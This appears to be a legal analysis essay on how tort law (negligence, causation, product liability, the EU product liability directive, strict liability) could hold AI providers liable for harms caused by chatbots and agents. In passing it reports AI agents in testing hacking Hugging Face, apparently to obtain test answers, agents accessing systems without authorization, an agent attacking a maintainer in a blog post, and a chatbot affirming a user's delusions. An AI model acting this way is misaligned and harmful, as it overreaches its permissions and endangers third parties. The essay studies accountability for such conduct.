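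The best source of such rules may be the provider's own safety framework. Courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard, partly because doing so would lead companies to write less demanding rules. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled their own reviewers. This allegation could be damaging in a similar way, because a jury could compare the leaders' decision with their staff's advice.

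Providers also cite their own procedures. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company answered that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health." Such testing helps a provider's defense only if it covered the harm that occurred. A test of how a model responds to a suicidal user is little evidence of whether it will encourage someone to attack his mother.

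Ramakrishnan points out that a company's records of a danger can show that it investigated responsibly, but can also prove that it knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to investigate. Juries can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to investigate as carelessness in itself, although they may never learn what a test that was never run would have found.

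Under the rule of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can automatically establish breach if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that happened. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against very dangerous misuse. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

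However, both laws are about disasters. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most stalking victims and hacked businesses could not rely on SB 53 for negligence per se. They could still show the jury a provider's framework to prove that the company knew about a danger and had a way to reduce it. Compliance would help the provider but would not be a complete defense unless a legislature made it one.

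### When an agent behaves unexpectedly

A company is not careless for failing to guard against a danger that no reasonable company would have anticipated. Agents choose their own steps, which makes it harder to judge what a company should have anticipated. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The developer could say that nobody predicted this particular mistake.

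The jury in the stove case would ask whether the developer should have expected an agent with control of a stove to cause a fire somehow. Nobody needs to have predicted exactly how the fire would start, because carelessness depends on the whole range of dangers a person creates. Abungu recalls an example of two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because each created the same dangers.

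Abungu adds that developers choose to build systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict. They could use simpler models, such as decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow, but they prefer neural networks because these perform better. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks developers should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty in court. The argument goes too far if it implies that a transparent agent was available, since no decision tree can write and debug a large program. But a developer that can't predict an agent's behavior can still limit what the agent can access, and the unpredictability is a reason to do so.

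Abungu would leave the rules on breach and proximate cause as they are, because juries already apply them flexibly. The proposal would mainly change how some states decide duty. It covers only personal injury, so it would not help a retailer that an agent had stolen from.

The outcome often depends on how broadly the jury describes the danger. The Hugging Face incident is startling if described narrowly, as agents attacking another company, apparently to find the answers to a test. It is less surprising if described broadly, as models hacking someone while a company tested their hacking skills. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) argues for the broad description when an AI system pursues the wrong goal, because companies know that this can happen and sell the systems anyway. Otherwise, they could escape liability by pointing out that each failure was new. In OpenAI's case, the signs of trouble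 weeks earlier made the danger foreseeable even if it is described fairly specifically.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

An outsider may be able to show that an agent did something very harmful, but not which decision inside the company led to it. Negligence law has long dealt with this kind of problem through a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

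Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI. A plaintiff who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as conduct that violates a clear safety expectation held by the model's users or by third parties. The jury could still side with the company. In a stronger version, the company would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

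Ramakrishnan's main reason is that the companies have most of the expertise. Many independent testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. Victims could struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify against a developer. One objection is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating will uncover less about how these companies work. He replies that a victim with a good claim should not have to pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Evidence of serious wrongdoing can also increase damages, so plaintiffs would still look for it.

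The rule would help the estate of Suzanne Adams. Ramakrishnan specifically includes cases in which a model leads a user to kill by confirming his delusions that people close to him are plotting murder, and ChatGPT allegedly told Adams's son that she had tried to poison him. The estate would still have to prove that those conversations led to her death.

It would help much less when an agent does what an attacker asks. The model that taught the beginner to program worked properly, and an agent that treats an attack as an authorized test of a client's network may also be working as its developer intended. In these cases, the victim would need to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

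Even a clear malfunction may be weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. A carefully tested model that fails dangerously once in 100 million conversations will still fail about ten times in a billion. The UK AI Security Institute's success in getting around safeguards suggests that careful companies' models also misbehave when attacked. Inferring carelessness makes sense when a model fails in ordinary use or in a way that basic testing would have caught, but it makes less sense when an attacker spent weeks finding an obscure way to trick the model. Letting the jury draw the inference therefore seems safer than requiring the company to disprove carelessness.

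### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

If the provider carelessly failed to check the attacker's identity, the but-for test requires the victim to show that the check would have prevented the attack. Showing that the attacker used the provider's agent is not enough.

Competing models make this difficult. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts with a provider's agent and succeed in 30. With a freely available alternative, they would have succeeded in 20. If the provider's agent never makes an attack less likely to succeed, those 20 victims would have suffered either way, and only ten of the 30 break-ins are due to the agent. Each victim can show a one-in-three chance of being among the ten. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so all 30 lose. In general, if p is the success rate with the agent and q the rate without it, the agent's share is

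(p − q) / p

These figures alone can show that the provider's agent more likely than not caused a victim's harm only if the agent succeeds more than twice as often as the alternative. If the alternative succeeds 20% of the time, the agent would have to succeed more than 40% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the identity check in the earlier example, which would have prevented 12 of the 40 intrusions. Each victim has a 30% chance of being one of the 12, which is too low to prove causation. Even if a jury found that the provider was careless toward all 40 victims, the provider would owe them nothing. It would then have little financial reason to run the check, even though the check is worth more than it costs.

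Plaintiffs can challenge the assumption that an attacker would have carried on as before. Without a good agent, some attackers would have given up and others could not have attacked as many targets. The table shows how much this matters, again assuming that the better agent never makes an attack less likely to succeed.

| What would have happened without the agent | Break-ins with the agent | Break-ins without it | Share due to the agent |
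|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make the same 100 attempts with the alternative | 30 | 20 | 33% |
| Attackers abandon 40 of the 100 attempts and use the alternative for the rest | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| Attackers manage only 100 attempts instead of 500 | 150 | 20 | 87% |

The case in the last row resembles the campaign against online shops, in which one person attacked hundreds of retailers. A shop could argue that the attacker would never have reached it by hand. The provider's best reply would be that an open-weight agent could have attacked just as many shops. That reply is plausible because DeepSeek's models took part in the campaign, but a jury would need to know how well those models performed without Claude.

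OpenAI could make a similar argument about Tumbler Ridge, since it says the shooter talked of switching to another AI tool. For the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, the plaintiffs must also show that the police would probably have done something in June 2025 that prevented a shooting eight months later. When a manufacturer fails to warn a customer, some courts presume that the customer would have followed a warning. Police officers have more choices than a customer reading a label, so a judge may hesitate to presume what they would have done.

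Judges sometimes relax the burden of proof. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither the required lifeguard nor a warning sign. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A victim could use the same reasoning against a provider that hosts its agent and carelessly failed to keep records of an attack.

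Zuchowicz v. United States (1998) goes further. A woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency toward victims who have strong evidence that an AI developer was careless. That could help victims when nobody knows how well the attacker would have done without the agent, but it would help less if reliable tests showed that the agent accounted for only a third of the successes.

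It might be fairer to make the provider pay each victim a third of their loss. Together, the 30 victims would receive ten full losses, which is the extra harm the agent caused. Some states allow something similar in medical cases, when a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a less-than-even chance of recovery. Courts have rarely extended this beyond medicine, and the method requires good estimates of both success rates.

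A different problem arises when nobody knows which model the attacker used. Lior suggests market-share liability, which the California Supreme Court adopted in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Women harmed before birth by the drug DES could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's sales. The pills were essentially identical, whereas AI models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards, and nobody knows how often attackers use each open-weight model.

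Ramakrishnan notes that this uncertainty favors the riskier kind of release. A hosted provider's logs can prove that its model took part in an attack, while an open-weight provider has no such logs. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage because a jury can find an unjustified open release careless, but the victim still has to identify the model.

### When the attacker's crime breaks the chain

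Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge (1910) applied the older rule on deliberate crimes. A railroad spilled gasoline in a street, and a man lit it with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had dropped the match by accident, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

Most courts now look at why the conduct was careless. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime does not prevent the defendant from being liable if the likelihood of that crime was one of the things that made the conduct careless. A provider that leaves a known burglar's account open is careless because he may commit another burglary, so it cannot use that burglary as a defense.

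The crime may still break the chain of causation when it is unrelated to the danger that made the provider's conduct careless. Suppose a provider carelessly releases an agent that sometimes deletes files by mistake, and a thief swindles a pensioner with a convincing letter the agent wrote. Fraud was not among the risks that made the release careless, so the pensioner would have to show some other failure by the provider, such as ignoring reports about this thief.

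Florida's Supreme Court applied a similar idea to dangerous materials in United States v. Stevens (2008), after someone killed a newspaper employee with anthrax sent through the mail. It held that a laboratory working with anthrax owed the public a duty to guard against theft and misuse. The precedent helps a victim if the provider let someone steal a powerful model. It helps less if the provider released a chatbot for ordinary use, because a chatbot is much less dangerous than anthrax and far more useful to the public. Kierans and colleagues make a comparable argument from nuclear power, where operators that fail to provide adequate security can be liable for harm done by others.

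Changes to a model can also weaken the causal link between the provider's conduct and the harm. Choi thinks a developer has a good argument when someone else has retrained its model and it now behaves very differently. But people routinely retrain open models to remove their refusals, so a provider that publishes weights should expect this. The provider would have a better defense if someone had added a dangerous ability that the original model lacked and that the provider had no reason to expect.

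Choi is less persuaded by the argument that an AI agent's own decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is responsible for the kinds of harm such a system is likely to cause. If agents counted as independent wrongdoers, developers could reduce their own liability by making the agents more autonomous.

### Dividing the loss

More than one party may have caused the same harm. Suppose a jury assigns 80% of the fault for a $2 million loss to an attacker, 15% to the provider and 5% to the deployer whose product the attacker used. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim collects $400,000 from the two companies and probably nothing from the attacker. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $2 million from the provider, which must then try to recover the other parties' shares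 from them.

States differ on which rule applies. In California, each defendant can be liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of pain and suffering. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, but its Supreme Court held in Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997) that a store could not reduce its responsibility for poor security by assigning fault to the gunman who shot a customer in its parking lot. The victims of the Florida State shooting would want the same rule applied to OpenAI. The rule has a good justification, because a company's duty to guard against a particular crime would lose most of its force if the jury could put most of the fault on the criminal.

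Victims can also lose part of their compensation through their own carelessness. The owner of the barge Anna C could recover only two-thirds of the losses from its sinking because the barge's attendant was absent. A retailer that ignored a known security flaw might also have its damages reduced. This reasoning does not apply to the retailer's customers or the people shot in Tumbler Ridge, who did nothing wrong.

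How a provider and a deployer share liability should depend on what each could have prevented. Ramakrishnan describes a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 would be harder to decide, because the institute chose the conditions and Anthropic trained the model.

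Lior would hold everyone who controlled an agent jointly and severally liable. This would spare victims from working out how the companies divided their responsibilities, but it could be harsh on a small deployer that had no access to the model's inner workings. The companies can agree in advance which of them will bear such losses, though the victim could still sue either one.

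## The agent as a defective product

In a product liability case, the jury mainly judges the agent rather than the provider's conduct, which it would judge in a negligence case. A victim may therefore not need to prove which employee or decision was at fault. But a court must first accept that an agent is a product, and that it can be defective even when it does exactly what a criminal asked.

### Why people who bought nothing can sue

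Product liability began with claims by buyers. In 1965 the American Law Institute endorsed strict liability for sellers of defective products, but took no position on whether bystanders could use it. The California Supreme Court held that they could in Elmore v. American Motors (1969). A Rambler had crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car, and there was evidence that the Rambler's drive shaft had come loose. The court let the people in the other car, who had bought nothing from American Motors, sue on the same terms as the Rambler's driver. It thought bystanders deserved more protection, if anything, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, and a bystander can do neither.

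Other states now generally allow claims by bystanders. The reasoning also suits AI, since a victim does not choose the chatbot that a former boyfriend confides in. But Elmore only widened who could sue. American product liability still generally covers only injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, so a cardholder whose only loss is money is no better off than in negligence.

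### How courts decide that a design is defective

A product can have a design defect, inadequate warnings, or a manufacturing defect, such as a missing bolt. Claims against AI companies are mostly about design and warnings, because a provider usually serves the same model to many customers.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product's design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents make this argument against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits their case because their son used ChatGPT himself. It is harder to apply to bystanders, many of whom have no expectations about the product.

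A court may then ask what the buyer expected. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the maker of fertilizer that they said had gone into the bomb. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the injured people's reasonable expectations should have mattered, not the farmer's. The objection is even stronger for AI agents, because an agent that breaks into a clinic for a hacker does what its buyer expected.

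The risk-utility test is fairer to bystanders because it counts their injuries along with everyone else's. The jury asks whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, much as it would in a negligence case. Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In the hypothetical clinic case, the alternative might be an agent that asks for proof of permission before probing somebody else's network.

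California makes the test easier for plaintiffs. Under a standard jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the victim must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence about a stricter agent were evenly balanced, the clinic would win on this point in California and lose in a state that follows the Restatement.

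A provider could argue that the dangerous ability is the product's purpose. That defense succeeded in McCarthy v. Olin (1997), a case about a mass shooting on a New York commuter train in which the gunman used bullets that expand on impact. A federal appeals court found no defect because the bullets worked as their maker intended. Judge Guido Calabresi dissented and would have asked New York's highest court to decide.

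Many customers likewise pay for an agent to find security holes. But a hosting provider, unlike a bullet maker, can leave that ability in the product and restrict who uses it and on which systems.

### What a warning can do for someone who never sees it

A warning can protect other people from a user who means no harm, though it will not deter an attacker. A drug label that warns patients against driving also protects everyone else on the road. Similarly, a notice that an unsupervised agent might publish things about strangers could have helped the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post.

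A product can also warn the victim directly, as Apple's AirTag does. The dispute over how well those warnings work has produced one of the closest precedents for agents.

### Stalking with AirTags

An AirTag is a $29 disc that people attach to keys or luggage so they can find them. Nearby Apple devices pick up its signal and relay its location to the owner. Stalkers hide AirTags in other people's cars and bags. In December 2022, Lauren Hughes and others sued Apple in federal court in San Francisco. They alleged that advocacy groups and others had warned Apple that people would use the device for surveillance (Insurance Journal, 2024).

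In March 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria let three California plaintiffs pursue claims against Apple over AirTag stalking, for negligence and for defective design under the risk-benefit test, as Law & Crime reported. All three alleged flaws that had made the tracking harder to understand and stop. Value the Markets' *Judge denies Apple's attempt to dismiss a class-action lawsuit over AirTag stalking* lists late or unclear alerts and the lack of any way to disable the device remotely.

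These plaintiffs could argue that a better alert would have cut the stalking short, without having to show that Apple should never have sold AirTags. Victims of long computer break-ins could use the same approach. If an agent identified itself and its provider to every system it contacted, that identification would be roughly equivalent to the AirTag's alert, at least where the attacker could not switch it off.

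Apple has changed the AirTag's design. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that potential victims originally got no notification for 72 hours and now get one after four to eight hours. Apple also added alerts that work across different makes of phone. The plaintiffs consider these changes inadequate, since a stalker can follow someone home in much less than four hours. An AirTag also makes a sound to reveal its presence, but stalkers can remove the speaker.

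Internal documents disclosed in the lawsuit also show that Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking between April 2021 and April 2024. Apple knew that its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use," and acknowledged that it should have consulted domestic abuse organizations before shipping. The remark about deterrence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no alert could prevent all stalking. The failure to consult is more damaging, because consulting would have taken little effort.

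Federal evidence rules bar a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might hesitate to improve a product if every improvement counted as an admission. The plaintiff can still use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this. California's state courts admit such evidence more freely in strict liability cases. The difference could matter to third-party victims because AI providers often update their safeguards.

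In November 2024, Chhabria dismissed the product liability claims of the Hughes v. Apple plaintiffs from outside California, at least temporarily, because the law of the place where each was harmed took precedence, according to Law360's *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*. In March 2026 he refused to certify three nationwide classes, according to Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026). MacRumors attributes the refusal to differences between state laws and between the stalking incidents. Victims then began to file their own suits, and by May Apple faced more than 30. No jury appears to have decided whether the AirTag is defective.

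People stalked by different ChatGPT users would face the same obstacle to a class action. Customers of a single hacked retailer would have an easier time because their claims would involve the same attacker, agent and logs, though they too may live in many states.

### Foreseeable misuse of an app

Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with a more basic defense in Maynard v. Snapchat (2022). Snapchat's "Speed Filter" displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2015, a driver who was allegedly using the filter at more than 100 miles an hour crashed into Wentworth Maynard's car and badly hurt him. Maynard and his wife sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that it knew people used the filter to record themselves speeding.

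The lower courts dismissed the case because, in their view, Snap had no duty to prevent someone else's deliberate misuse. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in choosing a design to reduce foreseeable risks, including risks from uses it did not intend, and it refused to make a blanket exception for intentional or wrongful misuse by third parties. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or whether it caused the crash.

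Lemmon v. Snap is a valuable precedent for third-party victims because providers publish accounts of how criminals misuse their agents, which helps show that the misuse was foreseeable. But a design claim requires more than foreseeability. Snap could remove its speed filter without making Snapchat much less useful, and it did so in 2021. A provider cannot remove an agent's ability to write code without ruining the agent, so the victim has to identify a safeguard that preserves most of its usefulness.

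### Whether software is a product

An AirTag is clearly a product, but an agent is software that many customers reach over the internet. In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Conway let the product liability claim proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defect arose from its design, but not from the ideas or expressions in it, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains.

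A missing age check is a matter of design, while an opinion voiced by a chatbot is expression. The distinction should help victims of agents, because a command that copies a clinic's records is hard to describe as expression. It is harder to apply when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions, because the harm comes through words but the plaintiffs blame training choices that made the model too agreeable.

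Garcia will probably not produce an appeal that settles the question, because the parties were heading for a settlement, as Calvert (2026) reported in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Other courts disagree. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

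Plaintiffs can win without settling whether software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

JCCP 5431, a group of cases against OpenAI, is California's next big test. Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (Superior Court of California, 2026) brought together twelve suits, including the one over Suzanne Adams's death. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame design choices such as humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and a memory that stores intimate details. OpenAI supported coordination, but Raine's parents and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it.

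The order paused all challenges to the complaints until a trial judge was assigned, which delayed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows the families still in court on December 1, and the proceeding appears to have produced no ruling on that question.

Google also argues, in a suit over a man's suicide, that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Each answer is new, but the model's weights and standing instructions stay the same between updates, and a jury could hear how the model responded to thousands of similar requests.

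### The European directive

The European Union has answered the question by legislation, defining software as a product in Directive 2024/2853. The directive's preamble extends this to AI systems that customers use through the cloud. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It does not treat information alone as a product, so European courts may have to draw a line like the one in Garcia.

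Victims will sue under national laws, which member states must align with the directive by the same date. If a state is late, a victim there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law consistently with it as far as they can.

Any natural person can claim, whether or not they bought the product. Companies cannot, so a hacked retailer has no claim under the directive. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of personal data files. A person could therefore claim if an agent wiped their family photographs, but probably not if it copied their bank details. According to the preamble, neither pure economic loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself.

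A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble refers to what the public at large can expect, which avoids the problem in the fertilizer case. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, which under the preamble includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Providers will argue that hacking is nothing like such misuse. Victims can reply that courts must consider all the circumstances, and that the public is entitled to expect some protection against a known kind of crime.

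If the agent is defective, Article 13 does not let the provider reduce its liability by arguing that a third party also helped cause the harm. The provider could not, for example, tell an injured person to collect 80% of the money from the attacker. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security hole in a product. An attacker who uses a working agent against someone else is a different case. Article 13 does not make the agent defective, so the victim still has to prove the defect.

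The directive makes proof easier for victims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions would most help someone injured by an agent that failed without being attacked. A victim of a deliberate attack would benefit mainly from access to the company's records.

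### Two American proposals

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, they say the bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. A developer would be liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if it had taken "all possible care," according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A jury could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred.

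The bill uses "deployer" for anyone who operates an AI product for personal or commercial purposes, which would include most attackers. A deployer who intentionally misuses the product could be liable as if they were the developer. That would rarely help a victim, who can usually sue the attacker already. It might even help the developer argue that the misuse, rather than a defect, caused the harm.

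The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) deals with misuse much more directly. It is a model bill for state legislatures published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would have to consider how well its safeguards resist foreseeable attempts to get around them, whether the developer monitors use, and whether people can report harm. If the developer failed to keep records for six years, the court could assume that the missing ones were unfavorable to it.

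The model bill would also cover many open-weight models. A developer would not be liable if someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, unless the developer should have known that releasing the model would make that alteration possible. Developers could therefore seldom avoid liability by showing that someone else had removed the model's refusals.

Safeguards would only need to be "reasonably robust." But a model could still be found unsafe even if its provider followed the state of the art, so a careful provider might struggle to know in advance how much protection was enough. The bill also leaves the rules on recoverable losses to each state, so people who lost only money would gain little.

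| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Senate bill, referred to committee in 2025 | Draft for states to adopt |
| AI covered | Software generally | AI systems | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Warnings | One factor in judging safety | Must inform ordinary users | Must help distributors, deployers and users avoid harm |
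| Several companies at fault | Each liable to the victim for the full loss | Deployer can stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach | Each liable to the victim for the full loss |
| Contract terms that limit liability | Not valid against victims | Unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | Void |

None of the three requires a warning to the person an attacker targets. For a stalking victim, an alert like the AirTag's would have to count as part of the product's safety.

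### Agents that nobody sold

Ramakrishnan argues that product liability cannot replace negligence because it covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so even a court that considered them products might find that the company had not distributed them commercially.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026 over that incident and others in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control. The incidents alleged in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and seek court orders instead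 of compensation.

The same gap appears when an employee steals a model, or when a developer gives a copy to an outside tester whose security it failed to check. Negligence law can cover both cases. It is less clear whether openly releasing a model's weights counts as commercial distribution. It arguably does when a company releases them to attract customers to its paid services, but it probably does not when the developer has no commercial motive.

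Courts could extend product liability to free releases, but Ramakrishnan points out that a hobbyist who built a free app on the model might then have to pay for a flaw that only the original developer could have found. The hobbyist would be part of the product's chain of distribution, and everyone in that chain can be liable for its defects. The EU directive avoids this problem by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers more internal use than American law does, because a company can put a product into service by using it in its own business. But that first use has to take place in the EU, which would probably exclude a test on American servers.

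The Future of Life Institute's bill may narrow the gap too. It counts a company that uses a model for its own purposes as a deployer, and treats the security of the weights as relevant to whether a model is defective. But it leaves the basic test of defectiveness to existing state law. A provider could argue that state law still requires a sale or distribution, and the bill does not clearly remove that requirement.

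Ramakrishnan also worries that a jury asked about a product's design will pay too little attention to how the company ran its service. In the clinic case, no alternative design would correct the employee's decision to leave the burglar's account open. The estate of a murder victim might face a similar problem if the provider's software flagged the killer and a human reviewer dismissed the warning.

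Plaintiffs in many states can bring a negligence claim alongside the product claim, but courts sometimes refuse to let a jury find a company negligent in designing a product that was not defective. Ramakrishnan cites Lambert v. General Motors (1998), a California case about a Chevrolet Blazer, for this point. A victim who sues on both grounds therefore has reason to base the negligence claim on what the provider's staff knew and did about the attacker's account, so that it can survive if the jury finds that the agent was not defective.

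## Liability without fault, insurance and compensation funds

Some attacks will succeed even when the provider's safeguards are as good as anyone could reasonably expect. The victim will then lose a negligence suit, and probably a claim over the agent's design too. Under strict liability the provider would pay anyway, as the shipowner in Vincent paid for the damage to the dock. Insurance and compensation funds can also pay victims, but they spread the cost among many companies, which changes how much any one provider gains by making its agent safer.

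### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule goes back to Rylands v. Fletcher, the English case from the 1860s in which a reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. American judges now apply it mainly to blasting, storing explosives and handling certain poisons.

A judge following section 520 of the Second Restatement weighs how likely the activity is to cause harm, how serious that harm would be, and whether reasonable care can remove the risk. The judge also considers how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger. A victim could make a decent case on the first three factors against an agent that can break into computer networks. But agents are now ordinary consumer products with many valuable uses, and location matters little for software that can run anywhere.

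Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires only that an activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors" and that it not be in common usage. Ramakrishnan expects the second requirement to become harder to meet as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous abilities. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as being in common usage even though a single utility may run them, which would weaken a victim's argument that the most advanced models are not in common usage because only a few companies train them.

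The words "all actors" are a bigger obstacle for victims of attacks, because the risk must remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A careful blasting crew can still crack the house next door, but a user taking reasonable care would not tell an agent to rob a clinic. The test therefore suits an agent that goes wrong on its own better than one that follows a criminal's instructions. It also requires physical harm, which excludes most fraud and data theft.

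### Why sellers usually escape

A company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage, but the company that sold it the dynamite usually is not. In Burkett v. Freedom Arms (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's Supreme Court held that strict liability requires a danger "inherent in the activity itself" rather than one that comes from improper use. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), Judge Posner similarly refused to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable after the chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that the rule covers activities, not substances, and that careful handling of the car would have prevented the leak.

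Maryland's highest court made an exception in Kelley v. R.G. Industries (1985), after a robber shot a grocery worker with a cheap, easily hidden handgun known as a Saturday night special. The court declined to apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, but held that makers of such guns could be strictly liable to crime victims because the guns had little legitimate use. The state legislature overturned the ruling in 1988. Even before then, a general-purpose agent would not have fallen within the exception, because it has many legitimate uses.

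A provider that hosts its agent does more than sell it, because it runs the model throughout the job. A victim could therefore compare the provider to a contractor who sets off explosives wherever the customer asks. The provider would reply that the customer chose the target and hid the real purpose. It could not say this about its own tests. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, without a request from any customer. A court might still decide that better containment would have removed the risk, which would favor negligence over strict liability.

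The rule could also apply to stolen models. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), thieves blew up an explosives magazine near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court imposed strict liability for storing the explosives even though the explosion was deliberate, because such a crime was not so extraordinary as to rule out liability. The precedent would help victims of a stolen model if they could persuade a judge that storing model weights is like storing explosives.

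### Weil's case for strict liability and near-miss damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks advanced AI belongs on the list. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues that the creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause, and a longer article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, develops the case. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and avoid liability for negligence, yet still release something very dangerous. A developer that had to pay for the harm regardless would have a reason to do more safety research or delay the release.

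This incentive is much weaker for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on removing the danger, even though the net gain to society would be $400 million.

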